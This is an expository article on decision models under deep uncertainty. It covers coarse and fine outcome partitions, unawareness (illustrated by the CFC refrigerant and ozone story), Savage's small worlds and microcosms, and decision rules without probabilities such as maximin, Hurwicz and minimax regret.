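# Coarse and fine outcome models in decisions under deep uncertainty, and the possibilities they leave out

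## How a decision model divides up what may happen

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they should choose, when they cannot be sure what will follow. Its basic tool is the decision model, a simplified description of a choice that lists the options, the things that may happen and the value of each result. Whoever builds the model has to sort the possibilities into categories. A farmer deciding what to sow may divide the coming summer into wet and dry, or into twenty levels of rainfall, and may never think of a new blight. The number of categories and how they divide the possibilities can change which option comes out best.

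The problem is most serious under deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the list of outcomes. Philosophers and economists ask what a rational person should do about a list that may be incomplete. Psychologists measure how the categories people are given shift their probability judgments, and policy analysts look for plans that still work if the list turns out to be wrong.

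### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is an option the decision maker can choose. A state is a way the world may be that the decision maker does not control, and an outcome is what results from an act in a given state. The choice of a gas for household refrigerators around 1930 illustrates how these terms relate.

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks could poison people or start fires. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked the engineer Thomas Midgley for something better. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* lists the desired properties as a suitable boiling point, stability, nontoxicity and nonflammability. Midgley and his colleagues chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and above all the one now labelled R-12. *Refrigerant Safety* (1994),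 in the ASHRAE Journal, says the work began in 1926, while Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010) says Midgley started in the autumn of 1928. The announcement came in April 1930, and commercial production began early in 1931. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society, Midgley inhaled the gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

A small table can represent the choice. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no historical record.

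| | Machine leaks (probability 0.1) | Machine stays sound (probability 0.9) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ammonia | Poisoning or fire: −100 | Cold food, cheap gas: 10 | −1 |
| Use R-12 | Repair bill, nobody hurt: 5 | Cold food, dearer gas: 8 | 7.7 |

The rows are acts, the columns are states and the cells are outcomes. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely a state is, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. A utility is a number that measures how much the chooser values an outcome. An act's expected value is the sum, over all the states, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. For ammonia that is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 10 = −1, and for R-12 it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7. The calculation assumes that the choice of gas does not affect the chance of a leak.

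The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) defends this rule for cases in which the chooser can draw up a table of each act's possible outcomes and fill in every number. When the chooser cannot do this, which Bradley thinks is quite often, the rule does not apply, though it is not false.

### Coarse and fine partitions

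The columns of the table form a partition, which divides the possibilities into categories that do not overlap and together cover everything the model considers. Many partitions can serve for the same decision. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk. She may use two states, rainy and sunny, or add wind and use four. "Rainy" in the two-state model then covers both "rainy and windy" and "rainy and not windy". The two-state model is coarse-grained and the four-state model is fine-grained, but these terms are relative, since she could split the four states again by temperature.

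The statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the theory its modern form, called the simplified model of one decision a small world. His grand world is the full description of everything the chooser cares about. Every table anyone has written down describes a small world, and Savage set out formal conditions under which a small world can stand in for the grand one.

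A partition covers everything the model considers, which may be less than everything that can happen. The refrigerant table is less complete than the grand world in ways that need different remedies.

### Differences lumped together, distinctions not drawn, outcomes missing

The column for a leak puts together accidents that an analyst can easily tell apart. Data in *Refrigerant Safety*, from 1994 and not from Midgley's own tests, show how much they differ. Air with 2,000 parts per million of ammonia kills half the rats that breathe it for four hours, while ammonia burns only when it makes up 15 to 25 per cent of the air, at least 75 times that concentration. A slow leak can therefore poison a family without any danger of fire. (For R-12 the lethal figure is 760,000 parts per million, and it does not burn.)

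The harm from a leak also depends on whether people are awake. Suppose four leaks in five happen while people are awake and can get out, with a utility of −25, and one in five happens while they sleep, with a utility of −400. The −100 in the table is the weighted average. For a family whose refrigerator stands outside a bedroom, the two kinds of leak may be equally likely. The average would then be −212.5, and the expected value of ammonia would drop from −1 to about −12. An analyst who uses −100 for every household ignores a difference she knows about, and she can split the category whenever the extra accuracy seems worth the work.

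She cannot do that when nobody has yet drawn the distinction. A model from 1930 might have had a single category, "the gas disperses", for gas that escapes from a refrigerator. Some gases soon break down in the air, while others stay there for decades. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) recounts that the first knowledge of where CFCs go came from James Lovelock, an independent British scientist who had invented a detector sensitive enough to find them. Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica in 1971, found CFCs all along the way and concluded that they accumulate because almost nothing removes them. Splitting a known category by a new distinction is called refinement. Before it, people have only coarse awareness, meaning that they have thought of the possibility, but under a description so broad that it hides large differences in value.

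Lovelock's measurements still did not reveal the danger. He wanted to use the gases to trace the movement of air between the hemispheres, and his 1973 paper in *Nature* said that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard" (quoted in Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*).

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, described the missing outcome, the destruction of ozone by CFCs, in a paper that *Nature* published on 28 June 1974. The stability that Midgley had listed as a virtue lets CFCs survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms. The resulting compound then reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can start again. According to Jacobsen's *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone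 Depletion*, one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer keeps most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light from reaching the ground.

Expansion means adding a possibility that no listed category covered, and it can change the table substantially. Suppose that each refrigerator's share of the damage to the ozone layer would lower utility by 30 units, and that the chance of such damage is 0.5. The expected value of R-12 then falls by 15, from 7.7 to −7.3, and ammonia becomes the better choice. With the same loss, any chance above 0.29 would reverse the ranking. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.

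Whether a new possibility counts as a refinement or an expansion depends on what the old categories meant. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, discuss a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and overlooks that the moth may also eat native plants and become a pest. Discovering this possibility refines her category "the moth eats the cactus" if that category left open what else the moth might eat, but it is an expansion if she had tacitly assumed the moth was harmless. In the refrigerant example, the utilities help to settle which it is, because a value of 8 for "cold food, dearer gas" makes sense only if nothing terrible also happens, so ozone loss lay outside that category.

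### Unawareness and uncertainty

A householder in 1930 who does not know whether her refrigerator will leak is uncertain in the ordinary sense. She can put a probability on the leak, have the refrigerator inspected, or buy insurance. She can do none of this about damage to the ozone layer, because she has never thought of it. Unawareness means not having conceived of a possibility, which is different from being unsure whether it is true. An outcome missing from a decision model for this reason is an unknown unknown.

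Being unaware of an outcome is different from giving it a probability of zero, although the arithmetic is the same because the unaware person's other probabilities already add up to 1. Someone who gives an outcome a probability of zero has considered it and ruled it out, and can be asked for her reasons. Asking an unaware person about the outcome would make her aware of it. Roy and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Grappling with Ignorance*, give this as a reason why laboratory experiments cannot capture unawareness, since describing the unimagined outcome to the participants would destroy the experiment.

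More evidence of the usual kind does not help either. Further tests on guinea pigs would have made the toxicity estimates more precise but revealed nothing about ozone. The discovery depended on someone asking what became of the gas in the stratosphere, rather than on new data. Schummer reports that Molina and Rowland finished the work in four months, largely by reading, because other scientists had already published every measurement they needed.

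Steele and Stefánsson define awareness relative to a particular decision. A person is aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in that decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Forgetting a possibility therefore counts as a lack of awareness, as does lacking the scientific concepts needed to consider it. The definition also fits the refrigerant case. By about 1970 scientists were publicly debating whether people might damage the ozone layer, and supersonic aircraft were among the possible causes they considered, but refrigerators were not. Schummer writes that nobody imagined a threat from CFCs when Lovelock set sail. Nobody considered ozone damage as a possible outcome of the choice of refrigerant until 1974, though the European Environment Agency acknowledges in *Late lessons from early warnings* that some may think important clues were missed before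 then.

Roy and Zeckhauser place such cases on a scale. Under risk, the chooser knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table or in an insurance company with long records of similar accidents. Under what they call uncertainty, she knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and under ignorance she cannot even identify the outcomes. Deep uncertainty includes the last two conditions and disputes over which act leads to which outcome. A company selling the first R-12 refrigerators might have been unsure how often they would leak. A few years of repair records would have moved that question towards risk, but would not have reduced the company's ignorance about damage to the ozone layer.

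A decision maker who suspects her list of outcomes is incomplete can add a catch-all category, "anything not listed". The partition is then complete by definition, and ozone loss would have fallen into the catch-all. Roy and Zeckhauser call her condition recognised ignorance, because she knows something may be missing but not what. She still has to assign the catch-all a probability, which raises separate difficulties, and a utility, even though it could include anything from a windfall to a catastrophe.

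Discovering one overlooked outcome can still leave others undiscovered. In 1975, a year after the ozone warning, Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*). In *Refrigerant transitions…again*, Calm divides the history of refrigerants by the criteria used to choose them. Until the 1930s, people used whatever worked. The criteria then became safety and durability, followed by protection of the ozone layer from the 1990s and global warming from about 2012.

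### Why nobody can use the finest model

An analyst can't avoid these errors of coarse models by describing everything, because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of categories. Drechsler quotes the statistician Glenn Shafer, who called Savage's grand world "an outrageous fiction". Ten features, such as whether the kitchen has a window or whether anyone sleeps next door, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 categories, so comparing two acts requires 2,048 utilities. Twenty features give more than a million categories, and thirty give more than a billion.

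As a model divides outcomes into more categories, it has less evidence for each one. An insurer in 1930 might have a year's records for 5,000 refrigerators, a tenth of which leaked. The coarse category "leaks" then contains 500 cases, and the estimated 10 per cent chance of a leak has a standard error (the usual measure of sampling error) of about 0.4 percentage points. If the insurer divides the same records among 1,024 categories, each contains about five machines. In a category where the true chance of a leak is 10 per cent, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five leaked. The standard error is about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the chance being estimated, so each of the finer model's estimates is close to a guess.

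Statisticians can recover some precision by assuming that each feature raises or lowers the chance of a leak by a fixed amount, whatever the other features are. They then have to estimate only 11 numbers instead of 1,024. But the model can no longer represent features that matter only in combination, and these may be why the analyst wanted more detail.

Bradley treats the choice of how finely to divide outcomes as a trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort of reaching it. A feature belongs in the model if the choice is sensitive to it and the chooser can judge its significance. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should therefore consider rain but not a dust storm on Mars. By that standard, the refrigerant engineers of 1930 chose their features well, since poisoning and fire had caused many accidents and they could test for both. But the standard applies only to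 features that someone has thought of. An engineer who divided leaks by ten known yes-or-no features of the house, the machine and the family would have had 1,024 categories and still have left out damage to the ozone layer.

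## When a coarse model gives the same answer as a fine one

Since nobody can use the finest model, every real analysis relies on a coarse one. Under the rule of maximising expected value, lumping cases together does no harm if the utility of each broad outcome equals the average utility of the finer cases inside it, weighted by their probabilities. The entry of −100 for an ammonia leak met this condition, so an analyst who splits the column into leaks while people are awake (−25) and leaks while they sleep (−400) gets the same expected value as before:

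0.08 × (−25) + 0.02 × (−400) + 0.9 × 10 = −2 − 8 + 9 = −1

### The averaging formula

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this averaging a basic principle of value. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives Jeffrey's formula for two propositions X and Y that cannot both be true:

U(X or Y) = U(X) × P(X given X or Y) + U(Y) × P(Y given X or Y)

The value of a broad description therefore depends on beliefs as well as tastes. Someone who prefers X to Y, and learns that X is the likelier of the two, should think better of "X or Y" than she did. Applied to an act A and any partition S₁ to Sₙ, the formula becomes:

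U(A) = U(A and S₁) × P(S₁ given A) + … + U(A and Sₙ) × P(Sₙ given A)

Splitting S₁ into two parts replaces its term with two terms, one for each part. The total stays the same because U(A and S₁) is the weighted average of the values of those parts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls an act's expected utility "partition invariant" if it is the same under all partitions of states. Without this property, two analysts could describe the same decision accurately in different tables, calculate correctly and still recommend different acts. Several rules for choosing without probabilities lack this property. It also requires the probability of a category to equal the sum of the probabilities of its parts, which is often not true of the probabilities people judge.

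Even expected utility loses partition invariance if the weights are wrong. The refrigerant table weighted each utility by the unconditional probability of a state. The philosopher David Lewis observed that this method works only for some partitions. Suppose a householder divides the possibilities into "the gas harms somebody", worth −100, and "the gas harms nobody", worth 10. Before she decides, she gives harm a probability of 0.05. Both gases then have an expected utility of 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5, although one is much more likely to cause harm. Lewis avoided the problem by allowing only partitions whose members specify how everything the chooser cares about depends causally on her act.

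Jeffrey's weights, P(S given A), allow for the difference between the gases, but they treat the act as evidence. If some medical condition both makes people nap and damages their hearts, napping is a sign of heart trouble without being a cause of it, and Jeffrey's formula counts the bad news against taking a nap. Causal decision theorists want weights that reflect only what the act brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by James Joyce that does this and is still partition invariant. Let P_A stand for the chooser's probabilities on the supposition that she does A. She forms them by moving the probability of each world in which she does something else to nearby worlds in which she does A, where a world is a complete description of how things might be. The value of a coarse cell is then an average over worlds:

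U(A and S) = the sum, over all worlds W, of P_A(W given S) × U(W)

To find the value of the act, she multiplies the value of each cell S by P_A(S) and adds up the products. Since P_A(S) × P_A(W given S) equals P_A(W) for a world W inside S, the result is the sum of P_A(W) × U(W) over all worlds, which doesn't depend on the partition.

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree more about the weights than about the averaging, which causal theorists also tend to accept, according to *Evidential and Causal Decision*. Joyce (1999), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, rejects Jeffrey's theory as a guide to choice because it sometimes recommends acts that are sure to leave the chooser worse off. But he keeps its account of value and credits the theory with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds".

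A person who follows Jeffrey may judge directly how bad "a leak" would be, without listing kinds of leak. But her judgment agrees with a finer model only if it already reflects the right mixture of cases, and the formula doesn't supply that mixture.

### One coarse outcome, two different mixtures

Lumping outcomes together most often goes wrong because two acts lead to the same coarse outcome but with different mixtures of finer outcomes within it. In Bradley's example, someone can walk or take a bus to an appointment. Suppose both would make her late today. If she is only a little late, the appointment goes ahead (utility 10), and if she is very late, she loses it (utility 0). A taxi would certainly get her there on time, but the fare lowers the utility to 8. These numbers are illustrative.

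| | Chance of being a little late (10) | Chance of losing the appointment (0) | Correct value | Value if "late" is worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 7 |
| Bus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Taxi | – | – | 8 | 8 |

A coarse model with a single outcome "arrives late" has only one utility for it. The midpoint, 7, wrongly ranks walking below the taxi and makes walking and the bus look equally good when they differ by 4. It happens to rank the bus correctly against the taxi, but it would wrongly rank the bus above a sure option worth 6. No other utility ranks all three options correctly either. Any number below 8 misranks walking against the taxi, any number above 8 misranks the bus against the taxi, and 8 makes all three tie.

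A shared entry is right for every act only if the cases inside the outcome have the same average value whichever act leads to it. That holds if every act gives the same mixture of cases, or if the chooser doesn't care which case she gets. A wrong entry may still leave the acts in the right order. The error in an act's expected value is the probability of the coarse outcome multiplied by the gap between the entry and the correct average. If walking and the bus each made her late only one day in ten, the errors would shrink from −2 and +2 to −0.2 and +0.2, and could reverse the order of the two acts only if their correct expected values were within 0.4 of each other.

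The analyst can repair the model by splitting "arrives late" into two outcomes, or by giving each act its own entry, 9 for "late on foot" and 5 for "late by bus". Jeffrey's formula permits separate entries because it assigns utilities to combinations of acts and states. Savage's theory does not, because it requires an outcome to have the same utility whichever act produces it.

### What Savage's tables require

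Bradley lists three conditions for applying Savage's theory to a decision table. Each act must have a definite outcome in each state, the value of an outcome must not depend on the state or the act, and the probabilities of the states must not depend on the act. Each condition is often easy to meet alone, but it is hard to meet all three together. Broad outcomes make it easier to say what an act leads to, but outcomes must be described in great detail if their value is to stay the same across states and acts.

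In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. If he is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, the outcome of adding it is indefinite. Savage deals with this by using four states instead of two, each specifying both whether the sixth egg is rotten and whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Drechsler calls this kind of doubt option uncertainty, and argues that people can turn it into uncertainty about states only in special cases.

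Bradley's example of health insurance fails the other two conditions. A simple table gives the buyer's income in good and in poor health, with and without a policy. But the same income can have a different value in poor health, because a sick person may need more money to pay for help or may get less enjoyment from the money. To describe outcomes whose value doesn't depend on her health, the buyer would have to specify the support she can expect from friends, the services the government provides and her state of mind, among many other things. Insurance may also make her careless of her health, which changes the probabilities of good and poor health.

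### Savage's small worlds

Savage knew that ordinary tables don't meet his requirements, and he examined what happens when they don't in section 5.5 of *Foundations of Statistics*. He imagined, "tongue in cheek", that a person has just one decision to make, how to live, and he asked when a smaller decision reproduces that one in miniature. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. Jones may think of these as three sure outcomes, but he doesn't know what any of them will bring. The convertible is fragile, which is worth accepting only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. The money would be especially valuable if someone in his family fell ill, but would lose value if prices rose.

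Savage therefore built small worlds out of pieces of the grand world. A small-world state is a set of grand-world states. "The summer is wet", for example, contains every complete description of the world in which the summer is wet. A small-world outcome, such as owning a convertible, is a grand-world act, because its final result depends on the grand-world state. A small-world act assigns one of these outcomes to each small-world state. A raffle ticket that wins a convertible if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry is one such act. The ticket has a final result in every grand-world state, so it is also a grand-world act. Savage ranked small-world acts by the expected values of the corresponding grand-world acts.

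An observer who sees only the small-world choices can try to work out the chooser's probabilities from her bets. Let h be a better prize and g a worse one, and let E stand for expected value in the grand world. A bet pays h if an event B happens and g otherwise, so its expected value is:

E(bet) = E(h given B) × P(B) + E(g given not B) × P(not B)

Adding and subtracting E(g given B) × P(B) turns this into:

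E(bet) = E(g) + E(h − g given B) × P(B)

The observer treats the prizes as sure things worth E(h) and E(g). On that view, a person whose probability for B is Q(B) should value the bet at E(g) + Q(B) × E(h − g). Setting the two expressions equal gives the probability that her choices reveal:

Q(B) = E(h − g given B) × P(B) / E(h − g)

Q(B) equals P(B) only if the average advantage of h over g is the same when B happens as it is overall.

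Suppose B is a wet summer, with probability 0.5, and a convertible is worth 2 in a wet summer and 6 in a dry one. A cash prize is worth 3 either way, and winning nothing is worth 0.

| | Wet summer | Dry summer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible for certain | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Convertible only if wet | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Convertible only if dry | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Cash for certain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
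| Cash only if wet | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cash only if dry | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

We can ignore the cash at first. The ticket that pays a convertible in a wet summer is worth 1, a quarter of the value of a certain convertible, so her bets imply a probability of 0.25 for a wet summer, although her actual probability is 0.5. The small world still gives the ticket the correct value, since 0.25 × 4 = 1. Savage proved that this always happens in a small world that satisfies his postulates (the conditions he thought consistent preferences should meet). The wrong probability exactly compensates for treating the prize as equally valuable in every state, so the same acts are best in the small world as in the grand one.

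Errors arise when someone combines numbers from different sources. An analyst might take the probability of 0.5 from weather records and the average value of 4 from the buyer's own estimate. He would then value the wet-summer ticket at 2, twice its real worth, and advise the buyer to give up a sure 1.5 for it. The revealed probability of 0.25 would be just as misleading to a farmer who used it to choose a crop.

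The discrepancy appears when cash is added as a prize. A bet that pays the cash in a wet summer is worth 1.5, half the value of certain cash, which implies that the probability of a wet summer is 0.5. The person is therefore indifferent between betting on wet and on dry for cash, but she strongly prefers to bet on dry for a convertible. This violates Savage's postulate P4, which requires that the prize not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. With these numbers she also violates P3, under which her preferences between prizes must stay the same whatever she learns about the state. She prefers the convertible overall (4 against 3) but the cash in a wet summer (3 against 2). If the cash were worth 1, she would violate only P4.

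### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies all seven of his postulates but may reveal the wrong probabilities. In a microcosm, the revealed probabilities are also those of the grand world. With a finite number of prizes, P3 to P6 can fail, but the other three postulates hold automatically.

The raffle needs one adjustment to qualify as a pseudo-microcosm, because P6 requires events with arbitrarily small probabilities. Suppose rainfall is uniformly distributed over a continuous scale, and the convertible is worth 2 anywhere in the wetter half and 6 anywhere in the drier half. If the only prizes are a convertible and nothing, all seven postulates hold, but the wetter half still gets a revealed probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Checking someone's preferences against the postulates would therefore not reveal the error.

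A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm if, for every pair of prizes f and f′ and every small-world event B with a probability above zero:

E(f − f′ given B) = E(f − f′)

Learning which event has happened may raise or lower the value of the prizes, but it must change every prize's value by the same amount. Savage's clearest case was a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum. For an ordinary person, the number drawn doesn't affect how much a car or a thousand dollars is worth, so the condition holds. It fails when the prizes are the convertible and nothing, because the difference between their values is 2 in a wet summer and 4 on average.

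Savage admitted that he had no workable way to test the condition. To check it directly, a person would have to know how much each prize is worth in different parts of the grand world, which is the detail a small world is meant to leave out. He thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm, but he called the lack of a usable criterion "ground for caution". Given the postulates, two prizes of different value would be enough to settle whether the condition holds if each kept the same value in every grand-world state, as the imaginary cash prize did. But the case of Jones shows that even the value of a thousand dollars can differ between states.

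Savage's theory requires many outcomes to be available in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object to this assumption. In their example, a traveller chooses a plane over a train and finds the flight cancelled, yet the theory requires her to evaluate an act that results in "arrived by plane" even in the state where no plane flies. They prove that two constant acts with unequal outcomes are enough to derive utilities, provided that each act being evaluated has finitely many possible outcomes.

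Their objection also applies to the obvious fix for the raffle, which is to replace "convertible" with two finer prizes, "convertible in a wet summer" and "convertible in a dry summer". The values are then stable, but the chooser has to rank an act that delivers "convertible in a wet summer" when the summer is dry. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives a more extreme example, an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it does not. Jeffrey's theory does not require the chooser to rank such acts.

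### Small worlds as arguments by analogy

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, drew the more general conclusion from the difficulties of Savage's theory that people construct small worlds, and construct probabilities and preferences within them. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The comparison is not always convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better. Savage's condition helps explain when the comparison is convincing. The draw from the drum is a game of chance whose result doesn't change what the prizes are worth, while illness changes what an insurance payment is worth to the person who receives it.

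The economist Ken Binmore sets a different limit in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). He considers a world small enough for Savage's theory only if a person can think through in advance every piece of information she might later receive. She asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of events, finds that her answers conflict, and adjusts them until they are consistent, a process Binmore calls "massaging". The adjusted answers determine her starting probabilities, and updating on evidence is then routine calculation. A game is a small world almost by definition, but scientific research is not, because nobody can foresee which possibilities scientists will later take seriously. Binmore compares applying the theory to research to using flat geometry for a large triangle on the earth's surface.

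Binmore supports this limit by reporting that Savage called the use of his theory outside small worlds "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Savage was describing something narrower, the demand that a person choose one policy for her whole life in its smallest details. But he did conclude that people can plan this way only for artificially small problems, and that choosing the problem is a matter of judgment. So Binmore's practical advice is close to Savage's, although the quotations do not show that Savage had Binmore's process of adjustment in mind.

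Meeting Binmore's requirement would not guarantee a microcosm. The raffle player could plan for every possible weather report and adjust her beliefs until they were perfectly consistent, and the value of her convertible would still depend on the rain.

### When unlisted matters can be ignored

Savage's condition compares a small world with a grand world that the chooser could in principle describe. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in *Bounded rationality and small worlds* (2008), consider a chooser who has never thought of some possibilities. They represent the world as a list of propositions that are true or false. Nature determines some, such as whether a hurricane hits Galveston, and the chooser decides others, such as whether she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston. She is aware of only part of the list. They ask when the best choice in her small world is also part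 of the best overall plan for someone aware of the whole list.

They prove that two conditions are jointly sufficient. One concerns utility. Let V be the utility of the matters she has considered and W the utility of those she has not. Total utility must have the form:

U = V + W + kVW

Here k is a constant, and 1 + kV and 1 + kW must always be positive. V may depend only on the events and decisions she has considered, and W only on the others. The events she has considered must also be statistically independent of those she has not.

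When k is not zero, the proof rewrites 1 + kU as (1 + kV) × (1 + kW). Under independence, the expected value of this product is the product of the expected values, so the choice that is best for V alone remains best whatever W turns out to be. When k is zero, total utility is V + W, and the result holds even without independence. Applied economists often assume that a person's wealth does not affect her attitude to a money gamble. Under that assumption, k = −1 when the two parts are sums of money that add together.

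An illustrative example with k = −1 shows why independence matters. A homeowner faces a flood with probability 0.5. With insurance, V is 0.5 whether or not there is a flood. Without it, V is 0.8 if there is no flood and 0.3 if there is. The averages are 0.5 and 0.55, so in her small world she should not insure. She has never considered that her employer might close. W is 0.8 if the firm stays open and 0.1 if it closes, and each is equally likely. If closure is independent of flooding, total expected utility is 0.7525 without insurance and 0.725 with it, so not insuring is still the right choice. But if the firm closes exactly when there is a flood, expected utility without insurance falls to 0.665, while with insurance it stays at 0.725. In that case she should have insured, even though every number in her small world was correct.

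Grant and Quiggin extend the result to a person who becomes aware of more possibilities over time. If similar conditions hold at every stage, she will still judge each earlier decision to have been the best, setting aside what she has since learned about which events occurred.

But a person with limited awareness cannot check the conditions, because they refer to possibilities she has not thought of. When engineers chose a refrigerant, the condition on utility failed. Damage to the ozone layer belonged to W, the part nobody had considered, but it depended on which gas they chose.

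## Decision rules whose advice changes when outcomes are split

Averaging keeps expected utility's recommendations from changing when outcomes are split, but it requires probabilities. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities, and what these rules recommend can depend on how finely the chooser has divided the possibilities.

### Four rules for choosing without probabilities

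Suppose a farmer can sow crop A or crop B and has no idea how likely a wet summer is. The utilities are illustrative.

| | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 10 | 0 |
| Crop B | 4 | 4 |

Laplace's rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to treat all the listed states as equally probable and choose the act with the highest average. Crop A averages 5 and crop B averages 4, so the farmer sows A. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, which is to choose the act whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is 0 for A and 4 for B, so the farmer sows B.

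The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. The chooser picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express her optimism, and scores each act as α times its best outcome plus (1 − α) times its worst. Crop A scores 10α and crop B scores 4, so she chooses A if α is above 0.4. Savage's minimax regret rule defines the regret of an act in a state as the best payoff available in that state minus the act's payoff, and the chooser takes the act whose largest regret is smallest. Sowing B gives the farmer a regret of 6 if the summer is wet, and sowing A gives her a regret of 4 if it is dry, so she sows A.

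The TU Delft lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) recommend Wald's rule for people in charge of health or safety, Savage's for elected politicians who may have to justify a decision afterwards, and Laplace's for people who can list all the possibilities and are unlikely to meet new ones.

### Repeated states and hidden variation

The farmer can split the dry summer by something that doesn't affect her crops, such as whether her neighbour buys a new car. Each crop then has the same payoff in both kinds of dry summer. Or she can split it by something that does affect a crop's payoff. Suppose that crop B gets blight in only some dry summers, and that its payoff of 4 was the average of −1 with blight and 9 without. The table below shows which crop each rule chooses, with the scores of A and B in brackets. For regret, a lower score is better.

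| Rule | Wet or dry | Dry summer split by the neighbour's car | Dry summer split by blight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | A (5, 4) | B (3.33, 4) | B (3.33, 4) |
| Maximin | B (0, 4) | B (0, 4) | A (0, −1) |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.3 | B (3, 4) | B (3, 4) | A (3, 2) |
| Minimax regret | A (4, 6) | A (4, 6) | B (9, 6) |

Splitting by the neighbour's car affects only Laplace's rule. Dry summers now fill two of the three columns, so their combined probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the farmer has learned nothing about the weather.

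Splitting by blight reverses all four choices. Under Laplace's rule, the choice changes because the number of columns does, as before. If the farmer also split the wet summer by blight, which does no harm there, the averages would return to 5 and 4. The other three choices change because the split shows payoffs that had been averaged together. The worst case inside a category is never better than the category's average, so describing an act in more detail can lower its maximin score but never raise it. Under maximin, an option that analysts have studied closely will therefore tend to look worse than one they have described in a single line.

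To get the entry of 4, the farmer also had to weight blighted and healthy summers equally. If she has no probabilities, she can't justify that average, and the coarse table was misleading from the start.

### What follows from ignoring repeated states

John Milnor compared these rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a study for the RAND Corporation. One of his conditions, column duplication, requires that duplicating a column in the table not change the recommended act. Laplace's rule violates it. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks this condition captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other, since somebody who knows nothing about the states has no reason to care whether a state is listed once or twice.

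Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, a paper that first appeared in 1972, wanted a rule that does not presuppose a fixed list of states. They imposed four conditions:

- Adding or removing options does not change how the remaining options compare.
- The names of the states and acts make no difference.
- Deleting a state that repeats another makes no difference.
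- If an act is among the best, so is any available act that is at least as good in every state.

They proved that a rule meets these conditions if and only if it depends only on each act's best and worst outcomes and never ranks an act lower for having a better best outcome or a better worst one.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short version of the proof, which the farmer's table can illustrate. Crop A pays (10, 0), and a mirror-image crop would pay (0, 10). The two differ only in the names of the states, so they rank equally. Splitting the dry summer by the neighbour's car turns them into (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10), which still rank equally because repeated states make no difference. Swapping the names of the first and third states turns (0, 10, 10) into (10, 10, 0), again without changing its rank. So (10, 0, 0) is exactly as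 good as (10, 10, 0). Any act (10, n, 0), with n between 0 and 10, is at least as good as the first and no better than the second, so it ranks equally with both, and the middle payoff makes no difference.

A farmer who obeys the conditions must be indifferent between (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0), although the first is never worse and is much better in one state. This violates strong dominance, the principle that she should prefer an act that is at least as good in every state and better in some. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can combine strong dominance with column duplication, transitivity, indifference to swapping equally uncertain states, and consistency when options are added.

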